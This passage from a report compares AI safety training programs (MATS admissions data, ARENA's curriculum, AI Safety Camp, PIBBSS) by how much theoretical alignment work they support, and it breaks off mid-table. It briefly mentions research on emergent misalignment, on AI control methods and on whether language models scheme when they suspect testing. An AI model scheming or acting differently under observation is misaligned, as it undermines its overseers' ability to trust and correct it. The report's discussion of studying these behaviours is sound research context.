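Streams ranked Theory applicants more often than Empirical ones, but a ranked Theory applicant was much less likely to get an offer. Of the 63 people on the waiting list, 39 had ticked Theory. Of the 114 ranked applicants who had not ticked Theory, 90 (79%) got offers.

The obvious explanation is a shortage of places with theory mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that the size of the cohort limits how many applicants get offers, but not how many a mentor can rank. If a mentor ranks thirteen applicants and has room for two, the other eleven can get in only through another stream. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* shows that Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, ranked thirteen people, as did Richard Ngo, whose stream is about groups of interacting agents. The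 Alignment Research Center ranked six. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, the average mentor could expect little more than one fellow.

Empirical applicants also had more alternatives. At least 34 streams took applications through the Empirical track, so someone who narrowly missed one had a reasonable chance of fitting another. For winter 2027, MATS lists six streams under Theory, none of them Demski's, and more than thirty under Empirical.

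A shortage of places would partly result from MATS's own decisions. According to *MATS mentor selection*, an account of the winter 2024–25 program, MATS decided which mentors should get additional fellows based on advisors' ratings of the mentors, how many fellows the advisors recommended and how many the mentors wanted. If MATS used a similar process in 2026, the number of theory places depended on its advisors' opinions of theory mentors as well as on how much time those mentors had.

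However, the same pattern could arise without any shortage. Suppose theory mentors rank everyone they would be willing to supervise, while empirical mentors rank only the people they expect to take. The longer lists would raise the share of Theory applicants who get ranked and lower the share of ranked applicants who get offers, even if both groups had equally many places. Theory also wasn't the only track with a low offer rate. Among ranked applicants, 43% got offers in Compute Infrastructure and 57% in Policy & Strategy, though 80% did in Technical Governance. Of the 42 ranked applicants who had not ticked Empirical, 19 (45%) got offers.

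Offers per stream would help to settle the question, but the tables give only rankings per stream, and only for streams that ranked at least five people. Demski, Ngo, the Alignment Research Center and the singular learning theory stream led by Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland made 37 rankings between them, so at least 38 of the 75 ranked "Theory" applicants were ranked only by other streams. Those probably included both small Theory streams missing from the table and empirical streams.

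A shortage of theory places still seems the most likely main cause, because there were few streams and Demski and Ngo ranked many people. But the data can't show how many of the 39 people on the waiting list were waiting for a theory mentor.

### The Empirical formula

At stage 2, MATS gave applicants a composite score for the Empirical track:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

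technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore made up 0.35 × 0.20 = 7% of the composite. Machine learning engineering made up 17.5% and software engineering 10.5%, or 28% together, four times as much as mathematics.

MATS also multiplied the research skills score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, adjacent to them or distant from them. For a pure mathematician, this could matter more than the weight on mathematics. The composite runs from 0 to 4. If each part has the same range, full marks in mathematics add 0.28 points compared with no marks, while an applicant with full marks for research skills loses 0.80 points if MATS judges their research to be distant.

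MATS had chosen the weights by judgement, so it checked them against mentors' decisions. *Are the composite weights right?* used data on 480 Empirical applicants at stage 3 with complete scores, 65 of whom mentors had ranked, to work out which weights would best predict the rankings.

| Attribute | Weight in the formula | Weight that best predicts rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
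| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

On this evidence, mathematics mattered about three times as much to mentors in the Empirical pool as it did in the formula. The zero for machine learning engineering may not mean that mentors disregarded it. The analysis set the fitted coefficient to zero because it was slightly negative, possibly because engineering scores tend to rise and fall with the other scores.

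The new weights also improve prediction only a little. They raise the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, from 0.67 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The margins of error overlap. A heavier weight on mathematics would have changed who advanced, but these data don't show that it would have produced a much better list.

### How Theory applicants were judged

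The analysis describes a composite formula for the Empirical track but none for Theory. All 2,203 applicants have an Empirical composite on record, including those who didn't tick Empirical, but this doesn't show that MATS used it to screen everyone.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that the fourteen lowest-scoring Empirical applicants who reached stage 3 by the normal route had an average composite of 0.06 out of 4. They can't have been among the roughly 600 highest scorers whom the formula was supposed to advance, so they presumably got through on another track they had ticked.

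MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* suggests something similar. People who applied to six to ten streams had a higher average composite than those who applied to three to five (2.07 versus 1.37), but streams ranked a slightly smaller share of them (17.5% versus 18.7%). Many in the lower-scoring group were probably applying to theory or policy mentors, who wanted things the Empirical formula hardly measures.

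MATS had no central test for theorists that summer. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* covers two central work tests, one of research judgement for Empirical applicants and one of policy writing. For winter 2027, only Empirical applicants take central assessments before choosing streams. So it is mostly mentors who judge theorists, though the central review of applicants' backgrounds and written answers may also contribute.

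Theory mentors seem to have applied their own standards. The Alignment Research Center tended to rank applicants lower when their Empirical composite was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal). Demski's ranking was nearly unrelated to the composite, at +0.15. Ngo's followed the mathematics score fairly closely, at +0.67, even though he sets no formal mathematical requirement. Each list had only six to thirteen people, so a few different choices could change any of these figures considerably.

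### Mathematicians and interpretability streams

Some mentors outside theory also wanted mathematicians. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* took the streams that accepted Empirical applicants and grouped them by type of research. For each of the three largest groups, it used logistic regression to estimate how each attribute affected an applicant's odds of getting ranked, with the other attributes held fixed.

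| | Interpretability | Dangerous capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applied | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

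Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a score rises by one standard deviation. For interpretability, one standard deviation more in mathematics multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2. Interpretability streams ranked 6.8% of their applicants. For someone who started with that chance, the extra mathematics would raise it to about 19%, and the same improvement in machine learning engineering would raise it to only about 8%. (The summary reports that control and oversight streams weighted mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in the table is +0.15.)

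Only 325 of the 604 interpretability applicants had complete scores, and the estimates have no margins of error. Those margins could be wide, since there were at most 41 successes. The mathematics score might also be a proxy for something else, such as a strong academic record. Neel Nanda's large stream has its own selection process and is not in the regression. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, ranked eight people and tended to place those with higher mathematics scores slightly lower (−0.30), though eight is too few to draw much from.

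Still, the large gap between the coefficients for mathematics and engineering suggests that empirical interpretability competes with theory for mathematically able people. A mathematician who ticks both tracks might appear on the lists of a theory mentor and several interpretability mentors. Only one of them can get her, because MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the matching process uses both sides' rankings to produce a single offer. In Summer 2026, 61% of those who accepted places went to one of their top three choices. Applicants' preferences therefore matter a good deal, but the analysis doesn't show how often people chose interpretability over theory.

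Some people who join an interpretability stream may still do theory, since a third of the interpretability papers from winter 2023–24 were mathematical or mixed. But a mathematician in such a stream will spend more time measuring trained networks than she would with Demski, and she will probably count as an empirical or mixed researcher.

### The coding test

MATS has used a commercial programming test since winter 2023–24. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, by MATS, compared test scores with admissions decisions and mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts before Summer 2026.

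| Cohort | Predicting admission (AUC) | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on the test were more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher than other fellows. The clearest pattern in the separate ratings was that fellows with better test scores were rated somewhat lower on commitment to the program's mission in all three cohorts.

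This is less paradoxical than MATS's title suggests, because mentors rated only people who had been admitted. Someone admitted despite a poor test score probably had other strengths, such as an unusually good research record. Low-scoring fellows could therefore do as well as high-scoring ones even if the test measured something useful. Other application data didn't predict ratings very well either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts.

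For Summer 2026, MATS used a different version of the test. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that it predicted only modestly which Empirical applicants streams would rank (AUC 0.61) and added almost nothing to the composite. That cohort had no mentor ratings yet. MATS had let fourteen people into stage 3 because of top coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. The other special routes were for Nanda's trainees and for people a language model had matched to particular streams, so no special route was specifically for outstanding mathematicians.

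The analysis recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight from autumn 2026. The autumn applicant who joined OpenAI's stream took a different coding test, mostly about writing evaluations of language models' output, and got in with what they considered a very low score. For winter 2027, only Empirical applicants have to take the coding assessment, which MATS warns takes three to five hours. A mathematician can avoid it by selecting only Theory, but gives up around thirty streams.

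## ARENA: a course in machine learning engineering

Many MATS mentors want fellows who can already write machine learning code, a skill ARENA teaches. ARENA's ninth course began in London on 5 October 2026. Its stated mission is to give talented people the "ML engineering skills, community, and confidence" to contribute directly to technical AI safety. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023), an earlier call for applicants, stated the aim more bluntly as preparing people for full-time careers as research engineers.

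ARENA's stated goals once left a little more room for theory. In its report on the second course, held in May and June 2023, ARENA listed three goals, including helping participants form their own views about different alignment agendas. The four current goals are to find good participants, teach them machine learning, introduce them to the AI safety community and speed up their move into the field. I wouldn't read much into the change, because the 2023 curriculum was already about building, training and examining neural networks.

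Participants still hear about research agendas from the people around them. The course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that also houses PIBBSS and Iliad, so participants may well talk to theorists there.

### Admission

Applicants fill out a form, take a coding test and have an online interview. ARENA selects mainly for technical aptitude, especially in Python, and for how likely the applicant is to work on safety instead of general AI development. The test for the January and February 2026 course was in the style of LeetCode, a website where software engineers practise for job interviews by solving short programming puzzles. A theorist could explain her interests on the form and in the interview, but would still have to pass the coding test.

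ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. It gives two figures for offers made, so its acceptance rate was either 5% or 6%, about the same as that of MATS.

The number of participants who had doctorates or were working toward them rose from seven of 29 in ARENA's first cohort to twelve of 26 in its second, while the number with at least a year's experience as software engineers fell from seven to four. The twelve came from fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA is therefore starting to draw on the same academics a theory program might want.

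### The curriculum

The course lasts four weeks, or five with an optional week of basics. On most days, participants work through programming exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants.

In the optional week, participants learn PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. They build networks that classify images and write their own version of backpropagation, which calculates how changing each of a network's parameters would change its error.

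The next week covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Participants build a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then study how such models work inside. For example, they train linear probes, simple classifiers used to test whether a piece of information can be read from a network's internal activations.

In the reinforcement learning week, participants train agents to earn rewards, starting with simple games. They then apply the same methods to language models, using human feedback or rewards from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

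The last taught week covers evaluations. Participants write a multiple-choice test for language models and run it with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build language model agents and can try some AI control methods.

The course ends with a one-week capstone project that builds on this material. ARENA strongly encourages participants to replicate a published paper, but it also supports other projects of a manageable size. Its example projects are finding a new circuit (a group of components in a network that together perform a task) and improving a technique for finding circuits. Both would normally be empirical work. ARENA's reports on its two 2026 courses don't list the capstone projects, so this report can't classify them as it did MATS's papers. But a one-week project based on these exercises is unlikely to produce a theorem, given that fellows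 in MATS's Theory track often need more than ten weeks.

### One exercise: finding a circuit

One ARENA exercise covers how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, predicts which of two names comes next in a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a probability of 68.3% to "Mary" and 2.3% to "John". It must be using the fact that John has already appeared as the giver, and students have to find which parts of the network do this.

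Participants first measure how much more likely the model is to predict the right name than the wrong one. They use the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In this example it is ln(68.3 / 2.3), or about 3.4.

They also need a second prompt for comparison, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. The model should now prefer "John". Suppose that the logit difference, still measured as Mary against John, is −3.4. A participant runs the model on this second prompt, but replaces the output of one component with the output it had on the first prompt. If the difference rises to −1.7, that component has restored a quarter of the original preference:

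(−1.7 − (−3.4)) / (3.4 − (−3.4)) = 1.7 / 6.8 = 25%

This technique is called activation patching. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Participants therefore write code that repeats the test for each head and displays the results as a grid.

The substitution can also go the other way. *Finding circuits in language models*, a study guide to two of ARENA's notebooks, explains that putting activations from the original run into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting altered activations into the original run tests whether it is necessary. A refinement called path patching changes only what one component passes to another, so participants can work out how the parts of the circuit connect.

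The exercise trains people to design a controlled intervention, write the code for it and interpret the measurements. Choosing a second prompt that makes a fair comparison takes careful thought, which a theorist might enjoy, but the result is a set of measurements on one trained model.

### Mathematics and alignment theory

ARENA asks for some knowledge of linear algebra, calculus and probability, and sends participants about eight hours of preparatory work on linear algebra and programming tools. This is far below the level of the graduate mathematics at Dovetail. In the reinforcement learning week, participants study Markov decision processes and use them to build agents that play games. MATS fellows used the same models to prove theorems about agents that allow people to shut them down.

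An older edition of ARENA's exercise repository recommended the circuit exercise to experimentalists and one on superposition to "theorists / mathematicians". In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the Anthropic experiments that participants replicate, a network with two hidden units can learn five features, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature interferes with its neighbours by cos 72°, or about 0.31 of its own strength. This would be a serious problem if the features often appeared together, but if each appears independently 5% of the time, a given pair appears together only 0.25% of the time, and the network gains more from storing the extra features than it loses through interference.

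The exercise consists largely of training small networks and seeing what they learn, though it involves some attractive geometry that a mathematician could probably turn into a theorem.

No unit teaches conceptual alignment as a subject. The closest is a chapter on "alignment science" that ARENA added in 2026, with five sets of exercises designed to take one or two days each. One set is about emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The others cover the science of misalignment, the interpretation of reasoning models, the psychology of language models and the use of AI agents as investigators. The exercises address important alignment topics by studying existing models. The evaluations week includes a small amount of conceptual work in threat modelling, where participants reason about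 how an AI system could cause harm in order to decide what to measure.

Participants don't seem to have asked for more theory. After the May–June course, they most often requested material on programming with AI agents, attacking models to find their weaknesses, scalable oversight and AI control. One asked whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing. But interpretability was the most popular topic in both 2026 cohorts, with 15 votes out of 29 and then 9 out of 26.

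### Participants' plans on the last day

ARENA surveyed everyone who finished its two 2026 courses, so its response rates are much higher than those of MATS's alumni surveys. However, it asked about careers on the last day of each course, so the answers don't show what participants did afterward.

| Situation on the last day | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job in AI safety confirmed | None reported | 6 |
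| In a hiring process | 4 | 6 |
| Actively applying | 14 | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 11 | 5 |
| Not planning to apply | None reported | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 26 |

(For the earlier cohort, ARENA's summary puts 24 people in the two "applying" categories instead of 25, and says that one person worked on alignment part-time and didn't plan to go full-time.)

All six confirmed jobs predated the course, so nobody in either cohort is known to have got a job because of ARENA by its last day. Three of the ten people in hiring processes said they were in them as a direct result of attending. Five weeks is too short to find a job, so this doesn't mean the course failed.

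The surveys don't show what kind of work these alumni do, because ARENA doesn't break the jobs down by role. Its calls for applicants mention alumni who became AI safety engineers at Apollo Research and METR, which both evaluate advanced AI systems, and at the AI Security Institute. These are presumably the careers ARENA is proudest of.

The evidence on skills is equally one-sided. In the later cohort, participants' average self-rating rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10 for building one kind of reinforcement learning agent, and from 5.0 to 8.1 for designing evaluations. Self-ratings are a rough measure, but the gains are large. ARENA reports no comparable ratings for understanding arguments about alignment, which is reasonable, since it doesn't claim to teach them.

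### Whether ARENA turns people away from theory

People who apply to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator have usually already decided to learn engineering, so this evidence doesn't show that ARENA turns potential theorists into engineers. Many would have learned engineering without the course, only more slowly. The May–June participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average.

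One survey result could suggest the opposite. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. ARENA doesn't report how their goals changed. Some may have given up on theory, but others may have moved from one kind of experiment to another, or become more confident about working in AI safety at all.

ARENA could also indirectly affect the balance between theorists and empirical researchers if people usually needed to attend it before joining a research program. ARENA says that alumni have gone on to the MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal programs, but gives no numbers. A MATS staff member gave a careers talk during the May–June course, so ARENA at least encourages participants to consider going on to a research program.

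MATS's admissions data might have supplied the missing numbers, since its Summer 2026 application asked which courses and programs people had attended. But MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that a bug in the form swapped the detailed questions. People who said they had been in a research program were asked about courses, and people who said they had taken a course were asked about research programs, so the answers are unreliable for anyone who hadn't ticked both.

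The form did record how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had taken part in. This number barely predicted whether a stream would rank them, with an AUC of 0.525 among all applicants. But the count weights ARENA the same as any other activity, so ARENA in particular may still help.

Most MATS applicants cannot have taken ARENA in person, because its courses are small. ARENA reported 28 participants in the first of its four most recent completed courses and 27 in the next, its September 2025 course. The last two had 29 and 26, bringing the total to 110. Even if all 110 had applied to MATS for Summer 2026, they would have been only 5% of its 2,203 applicants. If the four earlier courses were about as large, all ARENA alumni together would have made up about 10%. ARENA alumni could still be a large share of the people MATS accepts, since only 108 took up places that summer.

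Some people also join ARENA after other AI safety programs. Eight of the 26 May–June participants came from AI safety work or fellowships, including some who had recently finished another program. BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, lists ARENA, MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the competitive fellowships its alumni go on to.

ARENA's materials reach more people than its courses do, because they are free online and other programs use them. Someone could use the exercises to prepare for MATS without being counted in ARENA's figures. This would mainly help applicants to empirical streams, since people who apply only for Theory can skip MATS's coding assessment.

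ARENA probably affects the balance mostly by adding empirical researchers. Suppose a field has 20 theorists and 100 empirical researchers, and a course brings in 25 more empirical researchers. The theorists' share falls from 17% to 14%, even though none of them has left.

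## AI Safety Camp: part-time teams led by project proposers

At AI Safety Camp, people propose projects, recruit teams from the camp's applicants and work with them online for about three months. The camp has no syllabus, and projects have ranged from decision theory to handing out flyers in San Francisco about AI risk, so the amount of theory depends largely on who offers to lead.

### How the camp works

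Linda Linsefors started AI Safety Camp because she wanted other AI safety researchers to work with. The first camp, in 2018, accepted 25 of 32 applicants, and 21 came. Participants suggested topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. They prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days together in a hostel in Gran Canaria. The camp had no teachers, and teams had to find their own advisors because many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. It cost €11,572, about €550 per participant, and MIRI gave roughly a quarter of the donations.

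AI Safety Camp planned much the same format for Prague that October. By its fifth edition, the camp had moved online, and it published summaries from six teams that had worked together over four months. In 2022, established researchers proposed many of the projects. Since 2023, the organizers have invited much less senior people to propose and lead them, which has let the camp grow. The ninth camp, in 2024, had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

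People can lead a research project if they are a year into a doctorate or have completed a program such as MATS, PIBBSS or the camp itself, and AI Safety Camp considers other research experience too. Leads choose their own team members and must do some of the work themselves, with a minimum of ten hours a week set for 2025. The latest camp, the eleventh, was scheduled to include 14 weeks of project work between January and April 2026. At ten hours a week, that would come to 140 hours per person, or three and a half weeks of full-time work.

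Participants in 2026 probably weren't paid. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen set a fundraising goal of $300,000, which would have covered stipends of $1,500 for leads and $1,000 for team members who needed them. He raised $45,115, enough to run the camp but not to pay stipends.

### What the format offers theorists

A theory project needs little more than a few laptops, which suits a camp with almost no money. Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp* budgets at most $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Unlike MATS, the camp also doesn't depend on a few well-known theory mentors. Someone with an unusual theoretical idea can propose it, and Robert Kralisch, who helps evaluate proposals, is a conceptual alignment researcher.

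The camp's main disadvantage is that participants have little time. A MATS fellow who works full-time for ten weeks has about 400 hours. Camp participants have about a third as many, fit them around jobs or degrees, and often have to learn the subject first. A team of five has more hours in total, but five beginners can't prove a theorem five times as fast as one. A team lead who is a year into a doctorate may also be new to choosing research problems.

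Some leads use the camp for teaching instead. In 2025, Abram Demski, who also mentors in MATS's Theory track, gave his team of four a lecture on his agenda most weeks and met each of them individually. AI Safety Camp reported that all four helped revise his paper on the approach and that two became coauthors. This looks more like an apprenticeship than a research project, and may be a better use of 140 hours for someone new to theory.

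### Projects at three camps

The table covers projects from the second, eighth and eleventh (latest) camps, classified by the rule from the first section. For the second and eighth camps, it includes teams with a recorded output, classified mostly by the titles and authors' descriptions of their posts, papers and software. For the eleventh, it includes every project that AI Safety Camp announced, classified by its plan.

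| | Second camp (2018) | Eighth camp (2023) | Eleventh camp (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects counted | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| Conceptual | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mathematical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empirical | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Governance, campaigning, design or communication | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Unclassified | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Theory, as a share of all projects | 50% | 50% | 11% |

The three conceptual projects in 2026 were an argument that AI systems will struggle to keep their thought and action coherent, a search for the smallest set of assumptions that leads to human extinction, and a study of how AI might move to new architectures that people can't interpret. Matt Farr, who led the last project, also hoped to plan experiments to test his arguments.

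The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first two leave out teams that produced nothing. AI Safety Camp accepted 14 projects for the eighth camp, four more than the table covers. If none of those four was theoretical, theory's share was 36%. In 2026, theory's share would be only 19% even if both unclassified projects were theoretical. One of them probably was, since its lead, Jobst Heitzig, had run a theoretical project two years earlier.

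Theory's share fell mainly because the camp added other kinds of project. Theory projects went from five to between three and five, while empirical projects rose from one to nine. Campaigning and governance projects grew even more. Among alignment research projects in the four classes, theory's share still fell from 71% to 23%. But 2026 may have been an unusually low year for theory, because the 2025 camp had at least five theoretical teams, including Demski's.

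The camp's labels are a poor guide to how much theory it hosts. The first camp's four topics were agent foundations, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. For the eighth, the organizers mentioned theoretical research, machine learning experiments, deliberative design, governance and communication, which is roughly a division by method. By 2025, they were grouping some projects by purpose. The group "Evaluate Risks from AI" included a conceptual project on whether to think of language models as simulators and experiments on whether the models can discover scientific laws.

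### What Arb Research measured

In its review, Arb Research also made a preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. It gave no separate figure for theorists. If the share of new researchers doing theory matched the share of theory projects at the eighth camp, each new theorist would cost $24,000 to $60,000. With the 2026 share, the cost would be $108,000 to $270,000. Both estimates for theorists assume that people keep doing the kind of work they did at the camp, and many don't.

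The camp paid for the review, and critics doubted that a paid evaluator would publish bad news. Ellen said he and Linsefors had asked for neutral research and that the main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, although another member of Arb had attended early camps. Linsefors added that a bad result would have been useful because they had commissioned the review partly to test their own beliefs.

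A bigger problem is that the review covered past camps. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported some of those camps, thought the 2023 project leads were much weaker than those in earlier years. If so, the earlier results are weak evidence about the camp in its current format.

### Arguments over the theoretical projects

By early 2024 the camp was close to shutting down. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* lists $600,000 in funding up to July 2022. Nearly half of it came from the Future Fund, which closed when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in November 2022. The organizers ran the ninth camp without an income, then asked for donations to fund a tenth.

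The Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator considered paying only for the teams that looked promising, but found too few and recommended against a grant. In comments on one of the appeals, another critic worried about the camp's philosophical and conceptual focus, because researchers have often found it hard to choose useful alignment problems without evidence from experiments. The critic also found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's fundraising page, neither at a top conference.

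Ellen answered that the camp had never aimed to publish prestigious papers, and that most of the alignment research people now value didn't first appear in peer-reviewed venues. He pointed to about fifty outputs, many of them forum posts. This is a fair response to judging the camp by its number of papers.

The critic read one of the fifty posts, a report on "soft optimization" by a team at the eighth camp, and thought it slightly worse than a post of the critic's own that had taken one person nine weeks. The critic guessed that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on the report, but a team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said much of that went on learning the subject. One post can't show the quality of all fifty, but this one suggests that a part-time team of beginners produces theory slowly.

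Linsefors defended accepting any project that had a reasonable plan, a consistent account of how it might reduce AI risk and no serious downside. She argued that the solution to alignment might be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people can only explore if they are free to follow their own ideas. She expected participants to judge the proposals for themselves.

Her argument is stronger for cheap projects than expensive ones, which favours theory. But newcomers can't easily judge a theoretical agenda. They can at least see whether an experiment runs, but they may need months to recognize that an argument is confused, and the camp will have ended by then.

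Ellen's research drew the sharpest criticism. He believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he has promoted Forrest Landry's argument for this view. The critic gave the argument less than a 10% chance of being serious work but admitted to not understanding it. Ellen objected to dismissing it so quickly and said that the philosopher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. In 2025, Sandberg, Landry and Ellen worked with two others on a mathematical model of how the resources needed to control an AI system grow as the problem gets harder. They called it a first, exploratory step. A model like this has specific assumptions that critics can dispute, which the earlier essays often lacked.

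The shortage of money affected theorists even though they needed little computing. The organizers would have hired someone to help Kralisch evaluate technical proposals if they had raised $70,000 for the 2026 camp, but they raised less. For the twelfth camp, they plan to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously, which might help weak theory projects most. They also want to develop more projects aimed at slowing AI development, so theory's share could keep falling.

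### What happened to some of the teams

One team from the first camp stayed with theory until it had a publishable result. James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied what learning agents do when outcomes depend on predictions of their behaviour, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose box A always holds $1, and box B holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only B. Suppose also that the agent takes only B with probability *p*, and the predictor expects this with the same probability. Taking only B then earns 10*p* dollars on average, and taking both boxes earns 10*p* + 1. Since taking both earns more whatever *p* is, an agent that learns the value of each action will learn to prefer it and end up with $1 each time, although it would have earned $10 each time by always taking only B.

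The team proved that in some environments of this kind, a common class of learning algorithms can't settle on the best policy. They began in early 2018 and finished the paper in December 2020, so the ten days in Gran Canaria were a small part of the work. The paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Oesterheld later mentored theorists at MATS, and Linsefors kept organizing the camp.

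A theoretical project from the ninth camp led to experiments. To avoid the dangers of an AI system that maximizes an imperfect objective, Heitzig's team designed agents that try to reach a set target. An agent that should score 50 on average could, for example, choose at random between a plan expected to score 0 and one expected to score 100. The team published a series of posts on such designs. At the next camp, one member, Benjamin Kolb, led a team that implemented and tested ways of limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. Vladimir Ivanov, who had also worked with Heitzig's team, went on to study whether language models scheme when they get hints that someone is testing them, according to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. Heitzig returned in 2026 to lead another project.

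In 2022, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall worked on defining modularity, the tendency of evolved or trained systems to divide into loosely connected parts. They reviewed theories from biology and published a list of ten experiments for others to run. McDougall went on to run ARENA, and Bushnaq took up interpretability at Apollo Research, where he was first author of the degeneracy paper on MATS's winter 2023–24 list. That paper is mainly theoretical, so Bushnaq was still doing theory after he moved to studying neural networks.

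Einar Urdshals, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, made a similar move. At the ninth camp he joined a team that asked whether a system that optimizes well enough must have the internal structure of an agent. The team published a post on how to state this question formally. The team's leader, Alex Altair, now runs the Dovetail fellowship. Another member of the team, Mateusz Bagiński, had written about the neuroscience of human motivation at the previous camp, so he did conceptual or mathematical work at both.

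According to his ERA profile, Urdshals's research on agent foundations and interpretability began at the camp. At ERA, he used singular learning theory to analyse small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. That is probably mixed theoretical and empirical work, because it applies a mathematical theory to particular trained networks. The camp seems to have brought him into alignment, but his training in theory came from physics, and his next project was closer to experiments.

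## PIBBSS: researchers recruited from other sciences

PIBBSS looks for people like Urdshals, who learned to do theory as a physicist before he had any involvement with alignment. Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded it in 2021, under the name Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. They thought scientists who study intelligent behaviour in brains, animal groups or economies might have concepts that alignment researchers lack.

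The organization has since become Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but its fellowship is still called PIBBSS. For summer 2026, PrincInt offered fellows $4,000 a month and help with housing in London. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions on the mathematical foundations of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The first PIBBSS winter fellowship starts in November in Cape Town, with about 20 people.

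### Applicants, mentors and affiliates

In its call for 2024, PIBBSS described its founding idea as a bet that parallels between natural and artificial systems can help people understand important parts of the alignment problem. Evolution, for example, has produced many goal-directed systems, and biologists have theories about when it favours cooperation. In *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, the organizers were wary of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to think a borrowed idea would help.

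For that first fellowship, 121 people applied and 20 got places. The fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four people from physics and complex systems, and three biologists. Only four had any technical knowledge of AI risk beforehand, so the organizers ran a six-week reading group before the twelve-week program.

Applicants to the winter call submit a CV, a personal statement and, optionally, samples of work. They then develop a proposal and find a mentor during interviews. The call lists no coding test, so a philosopher who can't program has a better chance at PIBBSS than at ARENA.

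PIBBSS draws on much the same small group of theory mentors as MATS. John Wentworth, David Dalrymple and Abram Demski have mentored its fellows. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, a list of related posts, includes a call from Vanessa Kosoy for people to work with her in 2026. In 2023, PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organizers allowed this only if they liked the proposal and had good evidence that the person could work alone, and they thought the arrangement went well.

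In January 2024, PIBBSS began hosting research affiliates, who get longer support for their own research. According to PrincInt's *Affiliate Program*, affiliates receive $6,000 to $10,000 a month for six months, with a possible twelve-month extension. They need deep expertise in some field, but no experience in AI safety. PrincInt is not currently enrolling new affiliates.

### Projects in the first three years

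The organizers sorted the 18 projects of 2022 by subject. Four were in agent foundations, three were about complex systems, and two were about digital minds or brain-inspired alignment. Five addressed foundational questions about machine learning systems, two were about the ethics of machine learning, and only two were mainly experimental. A project's subject doesn't determine its method, but at least half of the projects were probably theoretical.

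The next two retrospectives describe each fellow's project, so the table can use the same classes as the earlier sections.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 18 | 12 |
| Conceptual | 7 | 1 |
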